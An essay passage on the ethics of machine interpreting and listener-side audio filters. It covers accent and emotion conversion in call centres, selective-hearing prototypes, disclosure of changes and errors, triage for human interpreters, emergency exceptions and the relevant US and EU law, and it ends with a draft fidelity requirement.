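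A separate comment, marked as the system's own, addresses most of the concern about spreading falsehoods. The audience hears that the influencer recommended bleach and, in another voice, that drinking it is dangerous. They therefore learn that she gives dangerous advice, which a silent correction would hide. Zahraei and colleagues count this kind of disclaimer as faithful for the same reason. They also distinguish a request to report what a source says from a request for advice. If the nurse asks the system whether the father is right, it can tell her the truth without misrepresenting what he said, and it should.

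Whether the system should comment unasked is less clear. Comments are difficult to fit into live speech, and AUSIT's code bars human interpreters from giving opinions even on request. Comments can also be unfair to the speaker. Suppose a town council uses machine interpreting for residents who don't speak English, and the system adds a note whenever one of them gets a fact wrong. Residents who make the same mistakes in English get no note, so the councillors may conclude that immigrants are unusually ill-informed. If the council wants fact-checking, it should fact-check everyone who speaks.

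## Filters that the listener chooses

Someone wearing headphones in a café can take them off and hear the room, but a landlord who doesn't understand Polish can't do without the translation. A perceptual filter therefore seems more like the wearer's own business than a translation does, though how far that is true depends on what the filter does to the sounds.

Suppose the man in the café is talking to a friend while a grinder runs behind the counter and a couple quarrels at the next table. His headphones could change what he hears in four ways.

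| Operation | What he hears | What he may wrongly believe |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting | Only his friend | Nobody else is talking |
| Weakening | A quieter grinder | The grinder is farther away |
| Substituting | The couple's words in calm voices | They are having a pleasant chat |
| Fabricating | Birdsong that the headphones generate | There are birds outside |

Selecting and weakening only take sound away. Substituting and fabricating also add something that nobody in the café produced.

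### Picking out sounds and speakers

Researchers at the University of Washington have built several prototypes that select or weaken sounds. *Semantic Hearing* (Veluri, Itani and colleagues, 2023) describes a noise-cancelling headset that suppresses nearly everything, paired with a neural network on a phone that puts chosen sounds back. It handled 20 kinds of sound, including speech, sirens, birdsong and crying babies. Twenty-two people rated how well they could focus on a chosen sound in real recordings. The average rating rose from 2.63 out of 5 for the unprocessed recordings to 3.80 for the better of two versions of the system.

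Oh, Itani and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-grained Soundscape Control for Augmented Hearing*, describe a newer system, Aurchestra, that gives each kind of sound its own volume control. It separates up to five chosen kinds into streams *s*<sub>1</sub>, *s*<sub>2</sub> and so on, multiplies each by the volume *v* that the wearer has set, and adds the results:

output = *v*<sub>1</sub>*s*<sub>1</sub> + *v*<sub>2</sub>*s*<sub>2</sub> + … + *v*<sub>k</sub>*s*<sub>k</sub>

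Setting the volume of traffic to 0.3 makes it quieter, and setting it to 0 removes it. But the output contains only sounds that have a stream, so the wearer also loses every sound he didn't choose, including ones he never thought about. The system processes six milliseconds of audio at a time to keep the total delay below 20 milliseconds, so the wearer doesn't notice it. On a five-point scale, seventeen listeners rated background noise 1.54 points less intrusive than in unprocessed recordings, and the chosen sounds stayed about as clear.

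Aurchestra merges the left and right channels, so someone who keeps car horns audible may not hear which side the car is on. Semantic Hearing keeps them separate, and its listeners misjudged a sound's direction by 23 degrees on average, compared with 18 degrees for clean recordings.

A phone app lists the sounds it detects nearby so that the wearer doesn't have to scroll through 20 kinds. When five sounds were playing at once, it listed about nine in ten of them. It did worst with short, sharp noises and tended to confuse gunshots, breaking glass, hammering and knocks on a door with one another. Oh and colleagues suggest letting users mark alarms or car horns as always important, but they haven't built this yet.

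It also matters whether the wearer names the sounds to keep or the sounds to remove. When Veluri and colleagues wanted to keep speech and remove the knocking on a door, listeners rated recordings 0.91 points higher when the system subtracted the knocks than when it extracted the speech, because extraction sometimes made the sound drop out. Subtraction is also safer because it lets through sounds the designers didn't anticipate, such as a branch cracking overhead, which a filter that keeps only named sounds would block.

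Other prototypes select which people the wearer hears. With the University of Washington's Target Speech Hearing, the wearer looks at a speaker for three to five seconds and then hears only that voice, even after moving around. The University of Washington (2024) also describes a "sound bubble" that selects voices by their distance from the wearer, though its developers trained it only for indoor use.

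Hu, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive Hearing Assistants that Isolate Egocentric Conversations*, built a system that needs no command. People in a conversation tend to take turns, so the system compares the rhythm of the wearer's speech with the voices nearby, works out who is talking with the wearer, and suppresses the rest. In recordings of real conversations mixed with other people's talk, it picked out the right person in 80% of turns overall, 85% when the wearer was talking to one person and 73% with two. It made a stranger clearer instead in only 2.2% of turns, so in most of its failures it just didn't make the right person clearer.

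The system also depends on the wearer continuing to speak. In one recording, the wearer was silent for more than two minutes, and the system failed until the wearer spoke again. This is a serious weakness for someone listening to a long diagnosis, who may be too shocked to speak. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that such errors can suppress voices the wearer needs to hear, and recommend a physical button to switch the system off.

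### Changing how a speaker sounds

Accent conversion changes a speaker's pronunciation but keeps the words and, ideally, the voice. In *Streaming Non-Autoregressive Model for Accent Conversion and Pronunciation Improvement*, Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2025) built a model that converts speech as it arrives. They used a synthesiser with native pronunciation to create examples of how each sentence should sound.

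Call centres already use the technology. Sanas, a Californian company, sells software that runs on an agent's laptop and changes the agent's pronunciation within 200 milliseconds, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *'The goal is not to erase accents'*. The call-centre company Teleperformance uses it for agents in India. Language Log's *A new voice morphing application* quotes an article in which Teleperformance's deputy chief executive said that customers sometimes found these agents hard to understand and that the software shortened calls.

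In March 2026 another Californian company, Krisp, moved accent conversion from the speaker's side of the call to the listener's. Its software changes the speech on the listener's own device without changing what anyone else hears, according to SiliconANGLE's *Krisp launches listener-side, real-time accent conversion* (2026). Within days, Krisp released a version for call centres that changes how customers sound to agents.

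To make a sound clearer, the software has to decide which sound it was. If a speaker's "fifteen" is hard to tell from "fifty", the listener will probably ask, but if the software turns it into a crisp "fifty", the listener will write down the wrong number. Sanas says its clients report shorter calls and happier customers, but those results wouldn't reveal such errors. The calls might even be shorter because listeners didn't ask.

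The Japanese telecommunications company SoftBank sells SoftVoice, a call-centre system that changes the emotion in a caller's voice instead of the accent (SoftBank, 2026). The system, launched on 2 February, measures the voice's pitch and intensity and makes an aggressive tone calmer before the operator hears it, without changing the words. In the company's tests, an index of perceived anger fell by more than 30%, and call quality and handling times did not get worse. SoftBank doesn't say how many calls or listeners it tested. A fall of that size suggests that operators would still hear some anger from a furious caller.

 

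A caller's voice can carry a warning that the words don't. *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* (2026) tested four AI voice systems on synthetic callers who spoke routine words while crying or sounding frightened. Five listeners recognised the intended delivery every time, but the AI systems mostly acted on the words alone. They ended a welfare call routinely although the caller was crying, and in 19 of 20 runs they approved a bank transfer for a customer who sounded frightened. An operator whose filter had calmed those voices would also have had only the words to go on. Fear and anger can both make a voice higher and louder, so a filter for aggression might also soften a frightened caller's voice, and SoftBank mentions no test of this.

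### Erasing objects from view

Diminished reality removes real objects from what a user sees through a headset. Typically, a camera films the scene, and software finds the outline of the unwanted object and fills the area inside with a guess at what lies behind the object.

A system can turn off one sound and leave the others in place, but when it removes a vase from view, it has to invent the wallpaper behind it. Even simple visual removal therefore involves a little fabrication. The invented wallpaper probably does no harm, but if the system erases a box on the floor, the user sees a clear path and may trip.

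Some evidence suggests that less clutter helps people concentrate. In *FocusAdapt* (2026), participants who arranged a room and assembled blocks finished faster and reported less mental demand with low or partial clutter than with high clutter. But they wanted to control what a system removed rather than have it clear away everything irrelevant, and they wanted to keep some objects that had a practical or personal role.

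Someone other than the viewer may choose what to remove from the view. *A Real-Time Diminished Reality Approach to Privacy in MR Collaboration* (2025) describes meetings in which people share a view of their real rooms through headsets, and the owner of a room removes private things from what the others see. This is much like putting medicine bottles in a drawer before guests arrive, which few people would call dishonest.

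### The argument from earplugs

Anyone may wear earplugs, draw the curtains or leave a noisy room, and nobody owes strangers on a bus their attention. A filter also blocks unwanted sights and sounds, but more precisely, so it seems people may choose whatever filter they like.

The comparison with earplugs is convincing for a commuter who turns down the traffic, or for a woman with hearing loss who wants to follow one voice at a crowded table. They give up some information and get something they value more. But earplugs only muffle or block voices, and the wearer knows she is missing something. If a filter makes a quarrel sound like a friendly chat, she has no such hint. A right not to hear the quarrel doesn't by itself establish a right to have a machine disguise it.

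People also forget their settings. Someone who sets her earbuds to suppress children's voices during a noisy week in March may still have the setting on in June, when a neighbour's child calls for help. Earplugs are harder to forget because they press on the ear, and most people take them out when they get home.

Many users never choose a setting. In *What Agents Actually Think About Accent Translation Technology*, published on the website of Sanas, which sells the software, Periatt (2026) writes that more than 97% of agents who have the choice keep accent translation turned on. The word "keep" suggests the software was already running. The agents were also at work, using a tool their employer had paid for. It would be more informative to start with the software off and count how many agents turn it on.

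Sometimes the employer decides. Sanas's co-founder Shawn Zhang told Canadian HR Reporter that more choice is better but that some clients prefer to deploy the software to everyone. Christy Zhou Koval, who studies accent discrimination at Queen's University in Ontario, thinks agents should decide for themselves. Some agents see their accent as part of their heritage, while others might feel more confident without it.

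The same applies to operators who use SoftVoice. Since October 2026, Japan has required companies to protect their staff from abusive customers. That gives an employer a good reason to offer a calming filter, but not to stop an operator from turning it off when she wants to know how upset a caller is.

A filter may also hide a warning. Someone who has chosen to hear only birdsong won't hear breaking glass, however well the filter detects it, because he asked it to remove every other sound. Tone can be a warning too. If a woman's phone makes her former husband sound calm, she may agree to meet him when she otherwise wouldn't.

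This narrows the argument from earplugs but doesn't defeat it. It works best for a filter that the wearer turned on herself, that only removes things, and that she can still notice.

### Agreeing now to be misled later

Suppose a woman with severe anxiety sets her earbuds on Sunday to make every angry voice sound calm. On Tuesday her brother shouts at her about their mother's care, and she hears mild irritation. She now has a false belief about how he feels, but she chose a setting that would give her such beliefs.

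People sometimes agree to be deceived. Volunteers for a psychology experiment may consent in advance to receiving misleading information, and a man who hates planning parties may tell his friends to surprise him. These deceptions end when the researcher explains the experiment or the guests reveal the party, but the woman never learns from her earbuds what her brother really sounded like.

The setting also covers more than she consented to. On Sunday she was probably thinking of strangers on the train, not her brother. A friend who had promised to shield her from angry people would see the difference and tell her that her brother's anger mattered, but the earbuds apply the rule to everyone. She could change the setting, but a filter that works well hides the events that would give her a reason to reconsider it.

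A person can consent to being deceived later, at least in the sense that she then has little ground to complain about it. Her consent is weaker if she didn't foresee the kind of case that comes up or has no practical chance to withdraw. Even if she consented, she will still be acting on a false belief.

Knowing the general rule isn't enough. If she remembers that any calm voice might really be angry, she won't infer that her brother is calm, but she also won't be able to tell from his voice whether he is angry.

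Suppose an operator takes 40 calls a day and four of the callers are furious. Without a filter, she can hear which four. With a filter that makes everyone sound equally calm, she knows that about four were furious but not which ones, so she can avoid reporting that customers are happy but can't tell whom to call back first. People also respond to a voice before they have time to reason about it, so she may treat a desperate caller as relaxed even though she knows about the filter.

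Knowing the general rule is therefore enough when nothing depends on the individual case. A man who plays artificial birdsong while he works can know that the birds aren't real, and he doesn't need to ask about a particular chirp. But if he sets his earbuds to add "thank you" to his colleague's requests, he will keep answering "you're welcome" to someone who hasn't thanked him and never agreed to the change.

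### The people on the other side

A busker can't complain if passers-by wear earplugs, and an angry caller has no right to frighten an operator. But people in a conversation rely on signs of what the other person has heard. They speak up if they see headphones and repeat themselves if they get a blank look. A listener-side filter can remove those signs. For example, Fisher (2026), in *Krisp Launches Customer Accent Conversion for Global Contact Centers*, notes that nothing changes from the customer's perspective.

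Most customers would probably not mind if software changed their accent for the agent. They want the agent to understand them, and it is tiring to spell out a street name three times. But it matters to them that the software gets the street name right.

Anger is different. A man whose bank card has stopped working abroad might raise his voice because he can't pay for his hotel. Through the filter he sounds fairly calm, so the operator pleasantly explains that a new card takes five days. He concludes that she doesn't care and shouts louder, but the filter softens that too. SoftBank's product can also play automated warnings to callers who use abusive language or stay on the line too long, so the man could get a warning about his behaviour without the operator understanding why.

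He can't expect her to put up with abuse, but he can reasonably expect that someone whose job is to help him can tell he is desperate. Limiting the volume of his voice would protect her ears and keep the urgency audible, but she would still hear the hostility.

When a company changes its own agents' voices, the customer is the one who doesn't know. United Steelworkers (2026) and two other Canadian unions told a parliamentary committee on 30 April that a telecommunications company was masking the accents of overseas agents. According to Reevely (2026), the unions argue that this hides from customers that companies aren't hiring Canadians. Rogers and Bell, two of Canada's largest telecommunications companies, say they don't change agents' voices. TELUS Digital uses accent software and has promised clearer disclosure, but it told Canadian HR Reporter that it doesn't use the software on calls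 with TELUS's Canadian subscribers. Zhou Koval thinks a company that doesn't tell customers about the change is deceiving them.

An accent is a poor guide to where somebody works, since many people in Canada grew up speaking Hindi or Tagalog. A customer who takes a standard accent as proof of a Canadian office is partly misled by his own assumption. The company is less to blame if it only wants its agents to be understood than if it is counting on that assumption. The customer could avoid the problem by running the accent conversion on his own phone, because he would then know that the accent he hears isn't the agent's.

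Another objection is on behalf of the agents. The UCLA Initiative to Study Hate worries that such software makes "automated voice assimilation", rather than empathy, the default response to customers' prejudice. The software may protect agents from abuse in the short term, but it also means that customers never have to get used to the agents' accents.

Two people with different filters can still share a conversation, just as someone with a hearing aid can with someone without one. They need what the philosopher Robert Stalnaker called common ground, which is what everyone present takes for granted, including what people have said. If one colleague hears a manager's real accent and another hears a converted version, they still have common ground as long as the conversion preserves the words.

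A filter that selects which voices a listener hears can disrupt a shared conversation. If a woman's headphones treat a man across the table as an outsider to the conversation, she won't hear his question, and he will think she is ignoring him. A filter that makes voices sound calmer causes a subtler problem. If only one of two colleagues uses it in a meeting, that colleague may say afterward that the manager seemed fine, while the other says he was furious. They can still discuss the budget he presented, but they will find it hard to agree on whether they are in trouble.

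### Rewriting that the sender approves

A system can suggest softer words to the speaker instead of softening what the listener hears. Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse*, tested this in October 2022 with 1,574 people in online chats about American gun laws. They paired people who disagreed, and in some pairs the language model GPT-3 regularly offered one partner three rewordings of a message before it was sent. One restated the other person's point, one acknowledged their view as legitimate, and one was simply more polite. The writer could send any of these, edit them or keep the original.

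Writers accepted 1,798 of 2,742 suggestions, about two-thirds. (Elsewhere the paper reports 899 replaced messages, exactly half of 1,798, so the acceptance rate is uncertain.) The people who received the messages benefited most. When the writer had been offered at least one suggestion, recipients rated the conversation 4 percentage points higher than people in chats without the assistant. Their willingness to respect political opponents rose by 2.5 points, and by about 6 in chats that ran to the planned length. The writers also became more respectful of opponents, but didn't rate their conversations higher. The assistant had no effect on anyone's views on gun laws, and the researchers found no lasting effect nearly three months later.

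The gains are modest, but the experiment shows that a system can make an argument less hostile without hiding anything from the writer. The writer reads the new version and decides whether to send it, so the recipient gets what the writer chose to say.

A rewrite can cause problems even if the writer approves it. Argyle and colleagues checked that the rewritten messages covered the same topics as the originals, but a message can stay on topic while its position weakens, as when "ban these rifles" becomes "I wonder whether some limits might help." A writer in a hurry might accept that change without noticing how much she has given up. The rewrite may also mislead the recipient about the writer. "I can see you care a lot about this issue" suggests that she has been listening, when she may only have clicked on a suggested message.

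The method suits text because a writer can pause before sending. Someone who records a voice message could also listen to a calmer version first. A speaker on a live call has no time to approve each sentence, so they would have to approve a general rule in advance, and would then face the same difficulty as the woman who set her earbuds on Sunday.

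## Disclosing a change, refusing, and exceptions for danger

A nurse preparing a patient for a minor operation tells him through a translation tablet, "Stop the warfarin tonight and start it again on Thursday." Warfarin thins the blood, so restarting it on the wrong day could cause a clot or a haemorrhage. A passing trolley drowns out the last word, and the system has only a weak guess at it. Most of today's systems would put the guess into a fluent sentence. The alternatives are more honest, but each takes up somebody's time or attention, or reduces their privacy.

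### What the tablet could do instead

| Measure | What happens | Main cost | Who should know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark the gap | A tone replaces the day | The patient still doesn't know the day | Both |
| Add a comment | A second voice says that the day was unclear | A few seconds | Both |
| Keep the original voice | The nurse stays audible under the translation | Two voices compete for attention | Listener |
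| Show low confidence | "Thursday?" appears in grey on the screen | The patient has to look and judge | Both |
| Ask for a repeat | The tablet asks the nurse for the day again | An interruption | Both |
| Correct late | The tablet replaces a wrong day with the right one | The patient may already have acted | Both |
| Keep a log | The tablet stores the speech and the translation | Privacy | Both, before they start |
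| Refuse | The tablet announces that it can't translate the sentence | The instruction doesn't get through | Both |
| Hand over | A human interpreter joins by phone | Waiting and money | Both |

Both the patient and the nurse need to know about the gap, because the patient is about to act on what he heard and only the nurse can fill it. If a tone plays only for the patient, he may be too shy to ask about it, and the nurse will think he understood.

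When one word is missing, asking the nurse to repeat it is usually best, because it takes about five seconds and gets the actual day. But asking becomes tiresome the third time in a minute, and it doesn't work with a station announcement or a speaker on a stage. In those cases, a short comment is the next best option.

Keeping the original voice audible helps a listener who knows a little of the language, and it conveys anger that a flat synthetic voice would lose. But Which?'s testers found hearing two voices at once distracting. A replay button would be less distracting, though it would require storing the last few seconds of everyone's speech.

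Confidence displays have some experimental support. Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, asked doctors whether they would give patients machine-translated discharge instructions. Automatic quality estimates helped the doctors rely on the translations when they should. Seeing the translation turned back into English helped them catch more of the clinically harmful errors, many of which the estimates missed. The doctors were reading, so they had more time than a live conversation allows. A tablet could still read back just the risky part and ask, "The patient will hear Thursday. Is that right?" That would also catch high-confidence errors that a confidence score might not flag, such as Amodei's "march" becoming the month.

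A late correction, such as "Thursday, not Tuesday", has to identify the mistake as the translator's, as it does in court. It also matters how soon the error is found. If nobody at a hospital notices it until that evening, the hospital has to phone the patient at home. *AI and Language Access in Health Care* (Haynes, 2026) describes a system from the start-up Opalite Health that lets staff view and correct translations as they happen.

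Reviewers can find such errors in logs only if the logs include the original as well as the translation, because the translation alone would show a sensible "Tuesday". But storing both means storing a patient's private medical information. Lexi, a start-up that Haynes describes, transcribes every conversation, and a team including clinicians and certified interpreters audits its work. For the free Translate app and translation on AirPods, however, Google and Apple don't sign the contracts that American health-privacy law requires. For an ordinary appointment, a reasonable compromise would be to delete the recording after a short period unless one of the parties asks to keep it.

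If an AI interpreter refuses and says so, the nurse and patient still need someone else to interpret. Haynes puts the price of a phone interpreter at roughly $2 to $5 a minute, but availability can be a bigger problem than price. Contra Costa Health in California has 11 full-time interpreters, and its staff described dropped calls, limited cover at night and patients in labour whose languages nobody could interpret, even with an outside phone service as a fallback. A hospital that promises a human backup should therefore test it at night and in the rare languages its patients speak, such as Khmu.

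Some patients would rather have a human interpreter from the start. According to AUSIT's *Position Statement on AI in Translation Interpreting* (2025), providers that use AI must inform clients or end users, who can then decide whether to accept it. Asking at the beginning is also easier than changing interpreters halfway through.

### Why warning about everything fails

A general warning like Apple's applies equally to every sentence, so it doesn't help the patient decide whether to doubt "Thursday".

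Warning about each doubtful sentence runs into a problem of numbers. Let *p* be the share of sentences with a serious error, *h* the share of those errors that a detector catches, and *f* the share of good sentences that it flags by mistake. Then

share of warnings that are real = *ph* ÷ (*ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Suppose a ward's system translates 200 sentences a day and gets two seriously wrong, and its detector catches 90% of serious errors but also flags 10% of good sentences. (These numbers are invented.) The staff would get about 22 warnings a day, only one in twelve of them real, and would soon learn to ignore them.

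Something like this has happened with prescribing software. Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006), in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed earlier studies and found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of alerts. Many of those overrides were probably correct, because the alert didn't matter for that patient. But doctors who often dismiss alerts correctly may, out of habit, also dismiss one that matters.

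Checking fewer sentences helps a lot. If the detector checks only the 20 sentences that contain a dose, a date, an allergy or a negation, and both errors are among them, *p* rises from 0.01 to 0.1. The ward then gets about four warnings a day, half of them real. But errors elsewhere get no warning, and staff may come to assume that a sentence without one is safe. A hospital that adopts selective warnings should tell its staff what the system doesn't check.

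This argument applies to possible errors, which the system can only estimate. Deliberate changes are different because the system can record each one it makes. If an employer has set it to remove swearing, it can mark every removal without false alarms. If the marks become frequent enough to annoy people, the employer can turn the filter off.

### Deciding when to use a human

Another approach is to decide before the conversation whether a machine should interpret it at all. The Interpreting SAFE-AI Task Force, a group that people from the interpreting industry founded in 2023, has proposed a way of doing this. The SAFE-AI Task Force (2024) announced its first ethical guidance that June. A few months later, slides titled the SAFE-AI Task Force's *Interpreting with Integrity* (2024) set out a triage in three steps:

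1. If the situation is not low-risk, use a human interpreter.
2. If it is low-risk and the content is simple, use AI.
3. If it is low-risk but complex, use AI with human oversight if the AI can handle the content, and a human interpreter if it can't.

A reminder about an appointment would go to the AI. An explanation of a library's rules on fines and renewals might go to the AI under human supervision. The nurse's instruction about warfarin would go to a human at the first step, even though it is short and grammatically easy. It makes sense to consider risk first because even a simple sentence can do serious harm if conveyed wrongly.

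The slides also show the triage as a flowchart, which requires human oversight even when the content is simple, though the written steps do not. A clinic would need to know which version to follow, since paying somebody to supervise every appointment reminder would remove much of the saving.

The triage broadly matches what users said in a survey that the market research firm CSA Research ran for the task force. Of 243 users, 54% thought automated interpreting was mostly or totally suitable for low-risk conversations, and 16% thought so for high-risk ones. But only 8% of respondents to the wider survey agreed that a machine interpreter was better than none. Someone struggling to breathe in an ambulance would probably prefer a machine to no interpreter. The survey began in November 2023, before most of today's products existed, and it included people who provide interpreting as well as people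 who need it.

In August 2025, the SAFE AI Task Force (2025) and the Coalition for Sign Language Equity in Technology released the first part of a toolkit for organisations considering buying such systems. Its five checklists cover an organisation's readiness, the setting, risk, vendors and procurement. The risk checklist includes rules for escalating to a human interpreter, and the procurement template requires a pilot and a human backup. The task force announced two further parts, one on technical specifications and one on law and practice.

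Slator's *AI Interpreting Solutions Evaluation Toolkit* rates risk on a five-point scale but leaves each organisation to define low and high risk for itself. A children's hospital and a car-hire desk need different thresholds, but an organisation saves money by classing more conversations as low risk, and the patient who bears the risk has no part in the decision. Publishing the thresholds, with examples of conversations on either side, would at least let patients and regulators object.

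A decision made in advance can also become wrong during a call. Someone who phones to cancel a dental check-up may say, "Don't book another one. I won't be around." The system then needs a way to bring a human into the call.

### When somebody may get hurt

Danger is the usual justification for letting a mediator break its own rules. American health-care rules make narrow exceptions for emergencies. Under the federal rule *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency* (eCFR), a hospital facing an imminent threat may rely on an untrained adult, or even a child, while it finds a qualified interpreter, who must then confirm or add to what the first person conveyed. *Language Access Provisions of the Final Rule Implementing Section 1557* (2024), a letter to health organisations from the Office for Civil Rights at the US health department (HHS), applies similar reasoning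 to machine translation. An ambulance crew may use it while somebody looks for an interpreter, but a qualified translator must check the translation as soon as practicable.

These exceptions relax the rules on who may translate and when someone checks the translation, but they don't allow anyone to change what the patient said. Three examples show why changing a message without saying so is rarely the best response, even when lives are at stake.

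**A threat of violence.** A man says to his neighbour through a phone that translates for them, "If your son parks here again, I'll break his legs." As with the chef's threat to his trainee, softening this would hide a warning she needs to keep her son away or report the man. If the phone refused to translate it, she would face an angry man without knowing why he was angry. Refusing could be even worse in a robbery, because the robber may attack a victim for not obeying a demand the phone didn't translate.

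The phone could offer her a button to call the police. It shouldn't call them by itself, because the threat might be a joke between friends or a mistranslation, like the mistranslation of "good morning" that got a construction worker arrested. If she makes the call, she can explain what happened and what she isn't sure of.

Silent change is easier to defend when the words would cause the violence. Suppose a kidnapper tells an accomplice through earbuds to shoot a hostage. A human interpreter who said "let him go" instead might save a life, and few people would condemn the lie. Refusing would be more honest, but the kidnapper might then just convey the order by pointing at the gun. So a silent change can be justified if the danger is immediate, no open alternative would work, and there is good reason to think the change will help.

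An earbud can seldom verify that these conditions hold. "Shoot him before he gets into the car" could come from a picture editor talking to a photographer. If the system refuses to relay the sentence, they can sort it out in seconds. If it says "let him go" instead, the photographer misses the picture and the editor blames him. A system allowed to lie whenever a sentence sounds dangerous would do so in many ordinary conversations for every one in which it saved somebody, so developers should program it to refuse instead.

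**A possibly suicidal remark.** The caller who cancelled his check-up said, "I won't be around." He may be moving abroad or thinking of killing himself. The system should keep the ambiguity so that the receptionist can ask him what he meant. Changing his words to "I'm moving away" would hide a possible warning, and "I'm going to die" would give them a meaning he may not have intended. The receptionist needn't fear that asking about suicide will plant the idea. In a 2014 review, Dazzi and colleagues looked at studies in which researchers asked people about suicide, and none found a significant increase in suicidal thoughts.

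Refusing to translate would be particularly cruel here, because the man may have found it hard to say even that much. A language model might also answer him directly with a crisis line number and leave his remark untranslated. The number could be useful, but the receptionist would never learn why he got it. It would be better to translate the remark, alert her that it may need follow-up, and offer to connect a clinician and a human interpreter. The man should know that they are joining the call.

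If he said the same thing to his sister through private earbuds, the system should translate it for her and do nothing more. She knows him and can act on it. If the system reported him to a stranger, he might not confide in anyone through a translator again.

A fraudster calls a retired man and tells him, through the man's translation app, "This is your bank. Move your savings to a safe account, and don't tell the branch." A faithful translation would help the fraudster. Silently replacing the message with something harmless would protect the man on this call, but he wouldn't learn that somebody was trying to rob him, and the fraudster could call again tomorrow.

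The app should translate the sentence and then add, in its own voice, "This kind of request is often a scam. Hang up and call the number on your card." That advice does little harm if the caller really is from the bank. It is also fairer than saying "This man is a fraudster", which the app can't verify.

Warning only the man is an exception to telling both parties. If the caller heard the warning, he could explain it away as a known fault in the app. Keeping it from him doesn't misrepresent his words, which the man has heard unchanged. If the fraudster is paying for the translation service, the company can also refuse to work for him once it has good evidence of the fraud. But if the app belongs to the victim, refusing may just push the conversation onto another service that gives no warning.

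### What the law requires

A duty to disclose that a machine is translating is different from a duty to disclose what it changed. Lawmakers have mostly imposed the first duty or required humans to review the output. The table shows the position as of December 2026.

| Law or bill | Status | Main duty relevant to machine interpreting |
|---|---|---|
| US health-care rule under Section 1557 | In force since July 2024 | Offer a qualified interpreter; have a human review critical machine-translated text |
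| California AB 3030 | In force since January 2025 | Add a disclaimer to clinical messages from generative AI that no licensed provider has reviewed |
| Texas Responsible AI Governance Act | In force since January 2026 | Tell patients when AI is used in their care |
| SPEAK Act (US) | Law since 3 February 2026 | Health department to publish telehealth guidance by 3 February 2027 |
| California AB 1242 | Held in committee on 13 August 2026; not law | Would not count AI as a qualified interpreter unless a person corrects it first |
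| Language Access for All Act (US) | In committee in both chambers | Would require human review of critical AI-assisted content |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Adopted in 2024, with duties set to start on 2 August 2026 | Inform people that they are dealing with AI; mark synthetic output |

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act covers nearly all health-care organisations (National Health Law Program, 2025). A court struck down its implementing rule's provisions on gender identity in October 2025, but the rest of the rule remains in force (Federal Register, 2026). The rule requires a qualified human translator to review machine translation if the text is critical to a patient's rights or access to care, if accuracy is essential, or if the language is complex, technical or non-literal.

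Human review works for documents. Haynes reports that interpreters at Children's Hospital Los Angeles review AI drafts of discharge instructions, which cut the work from about two hours to five to ten minutes per discharge. Live speech leaves no time for such a review. It is also unclear how the review requirement applies to speech, because eCFR's *Definitions* describes machine translation as "text-based", sometimes with audio input or output. A cascade fits that description reasonably well, but a direct speech model may not, even though the patient would hear much the same thing from either.

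However, a hospital can't avoid the rule by buying a direct model. It must still offer a qualified interpreter to a patient who needs one, though the patient may decline. Nguyen (2026), in *AI In Healthcare Translation And Interpretive Services*, finds that the federal framework neither clearly includes nor excludes AI. Haynes argues more firmly that AI can't replace a human interpreter in clinical, legal or consent-related conversations. The duty to offer a human interpreter supports Haynes, but the rule gives little guidance on what a hospital must do if a patient declines the interpreter and chooses the tablet.

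The federal rule doesn't require hospitals to tell patients when a machine has translated something. Nguyen notes that the health department considered requiring this notice in May 2024 and decided against it. The department's nonbinding December letter recommends warning patients that unreviewed translations may contain errors.

California and Texas require disclosure. Under California's AB 3030, a spoken message needs a disclaimer at the beginning and the end, along with instructions for reaching a human. The law was written for messages that AI generates, so it may not cover a translation of a doctor's own words. In an emergency, Texas lets providers delay their notice but still requires it.

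The other American measures are about human involvement. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1242* (2025) would have required a person to correct AI interpreting before it reached its audience, which would have ruled out most live use by the state's health and human services agency. *Two Bills, One Direction*, by BIG Language Solutions, a company that sells language services, says the SPEAK Act has a hard compliance deadline. That deadline is for the health department to publish guidance on matters such as bringing interpreters into video appointments. The same article reports that the Justice Department encouraged agencies in July 2025 to cut "non-essential" multilingual services and use more AI translation. The Language Access for All Act would instead require human review of critical communications, but it has not left committee.

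Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of AI systems that interact directly with people to ensure that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. Synthetic audio and text must also carry a machine-readable mark. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving systems already on sale more time to add the marks. Systems that don't substantially alter the user's input or its meaning are exempt from marking. Article 50 doesn't mention translation, but this exemption might cover a faithful translation and not a softened one. Even if a softened translation had to carry a mark, the mark would only identify the voice as synthetic, so a landlord listening to it would still not learn that his tenant had given him a deadline.

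The American definition of a qualified interpreter comes closer to a duty of fidelity. It requires the ability to interpret "without changes, omissions, or additions" and to preserve the tone, sentiment and emotional level of the original. But the definition sets a standard for the interpreter a hospital must offer, and doesn't require anyone to tell a patient when a tablet has failed to meet that standard.

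## Writing a fidelity requirement and measuring it

The American definition of a qualified interpreter forbids "changes, omissions, or additions". To test a translation tablet against that definition, a hospital would first have to decide what counts as a change. People who agree that fidelity matters may mean different things by it. *What do the metrics mean?* (Downie and Moorkens, 2026) describes a philosophy conference where every client told a researcher that fidelity to the meaning of the original speech was the most important quality of interpreting, but no two clients agreed on what that meant. A usable requirement therefore has to specify what a translation must preserve and how testers can check it.

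### A draft in eight clauses

No existing code covers all of this for machines. The following proposal adapts the codes for court and health-care interpreters, Nord's duty to tell readers about departures from the source, and the argument that a mediator vouches that its output matches the source.

1. The rendition keeps every claim, request, name, number, date, negation and condition that the listener might act on.
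2. It keeps the force of what the speaker said, so a demand stays a demand and a joke stays a joke.
3. It keeps hedges, anger and coarseness at about the strength that speakers of the original language would hear.
4. It keeps clear whose words are whose, and the system uses a different voice or typeface for anything it adds itself.
5. The system makes no deliberate change to any of these without giving the listener a sign.
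6. When the system leaves something out on purpose or fails to catch it, it marks the place and, if it can, tells the listener what kind of thing is missing.
7. When it discovers an error that could affect a decision, it corrects the error promptly and identifies it as the translator's.
8. Users may adjust some settings, but no setting switches off clauses 4 to 7.

The last clause needs the most detail, because settings are where a company could quietly undo the rest.

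| Setting | Who may choose it | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Bleeping of swear words | Listener | Each bleep is audible and covers only the swear word |
| A summary in place of the full speech | Listener | The system labels it as a summary |
| Politer wording | Speaker | Not in court |
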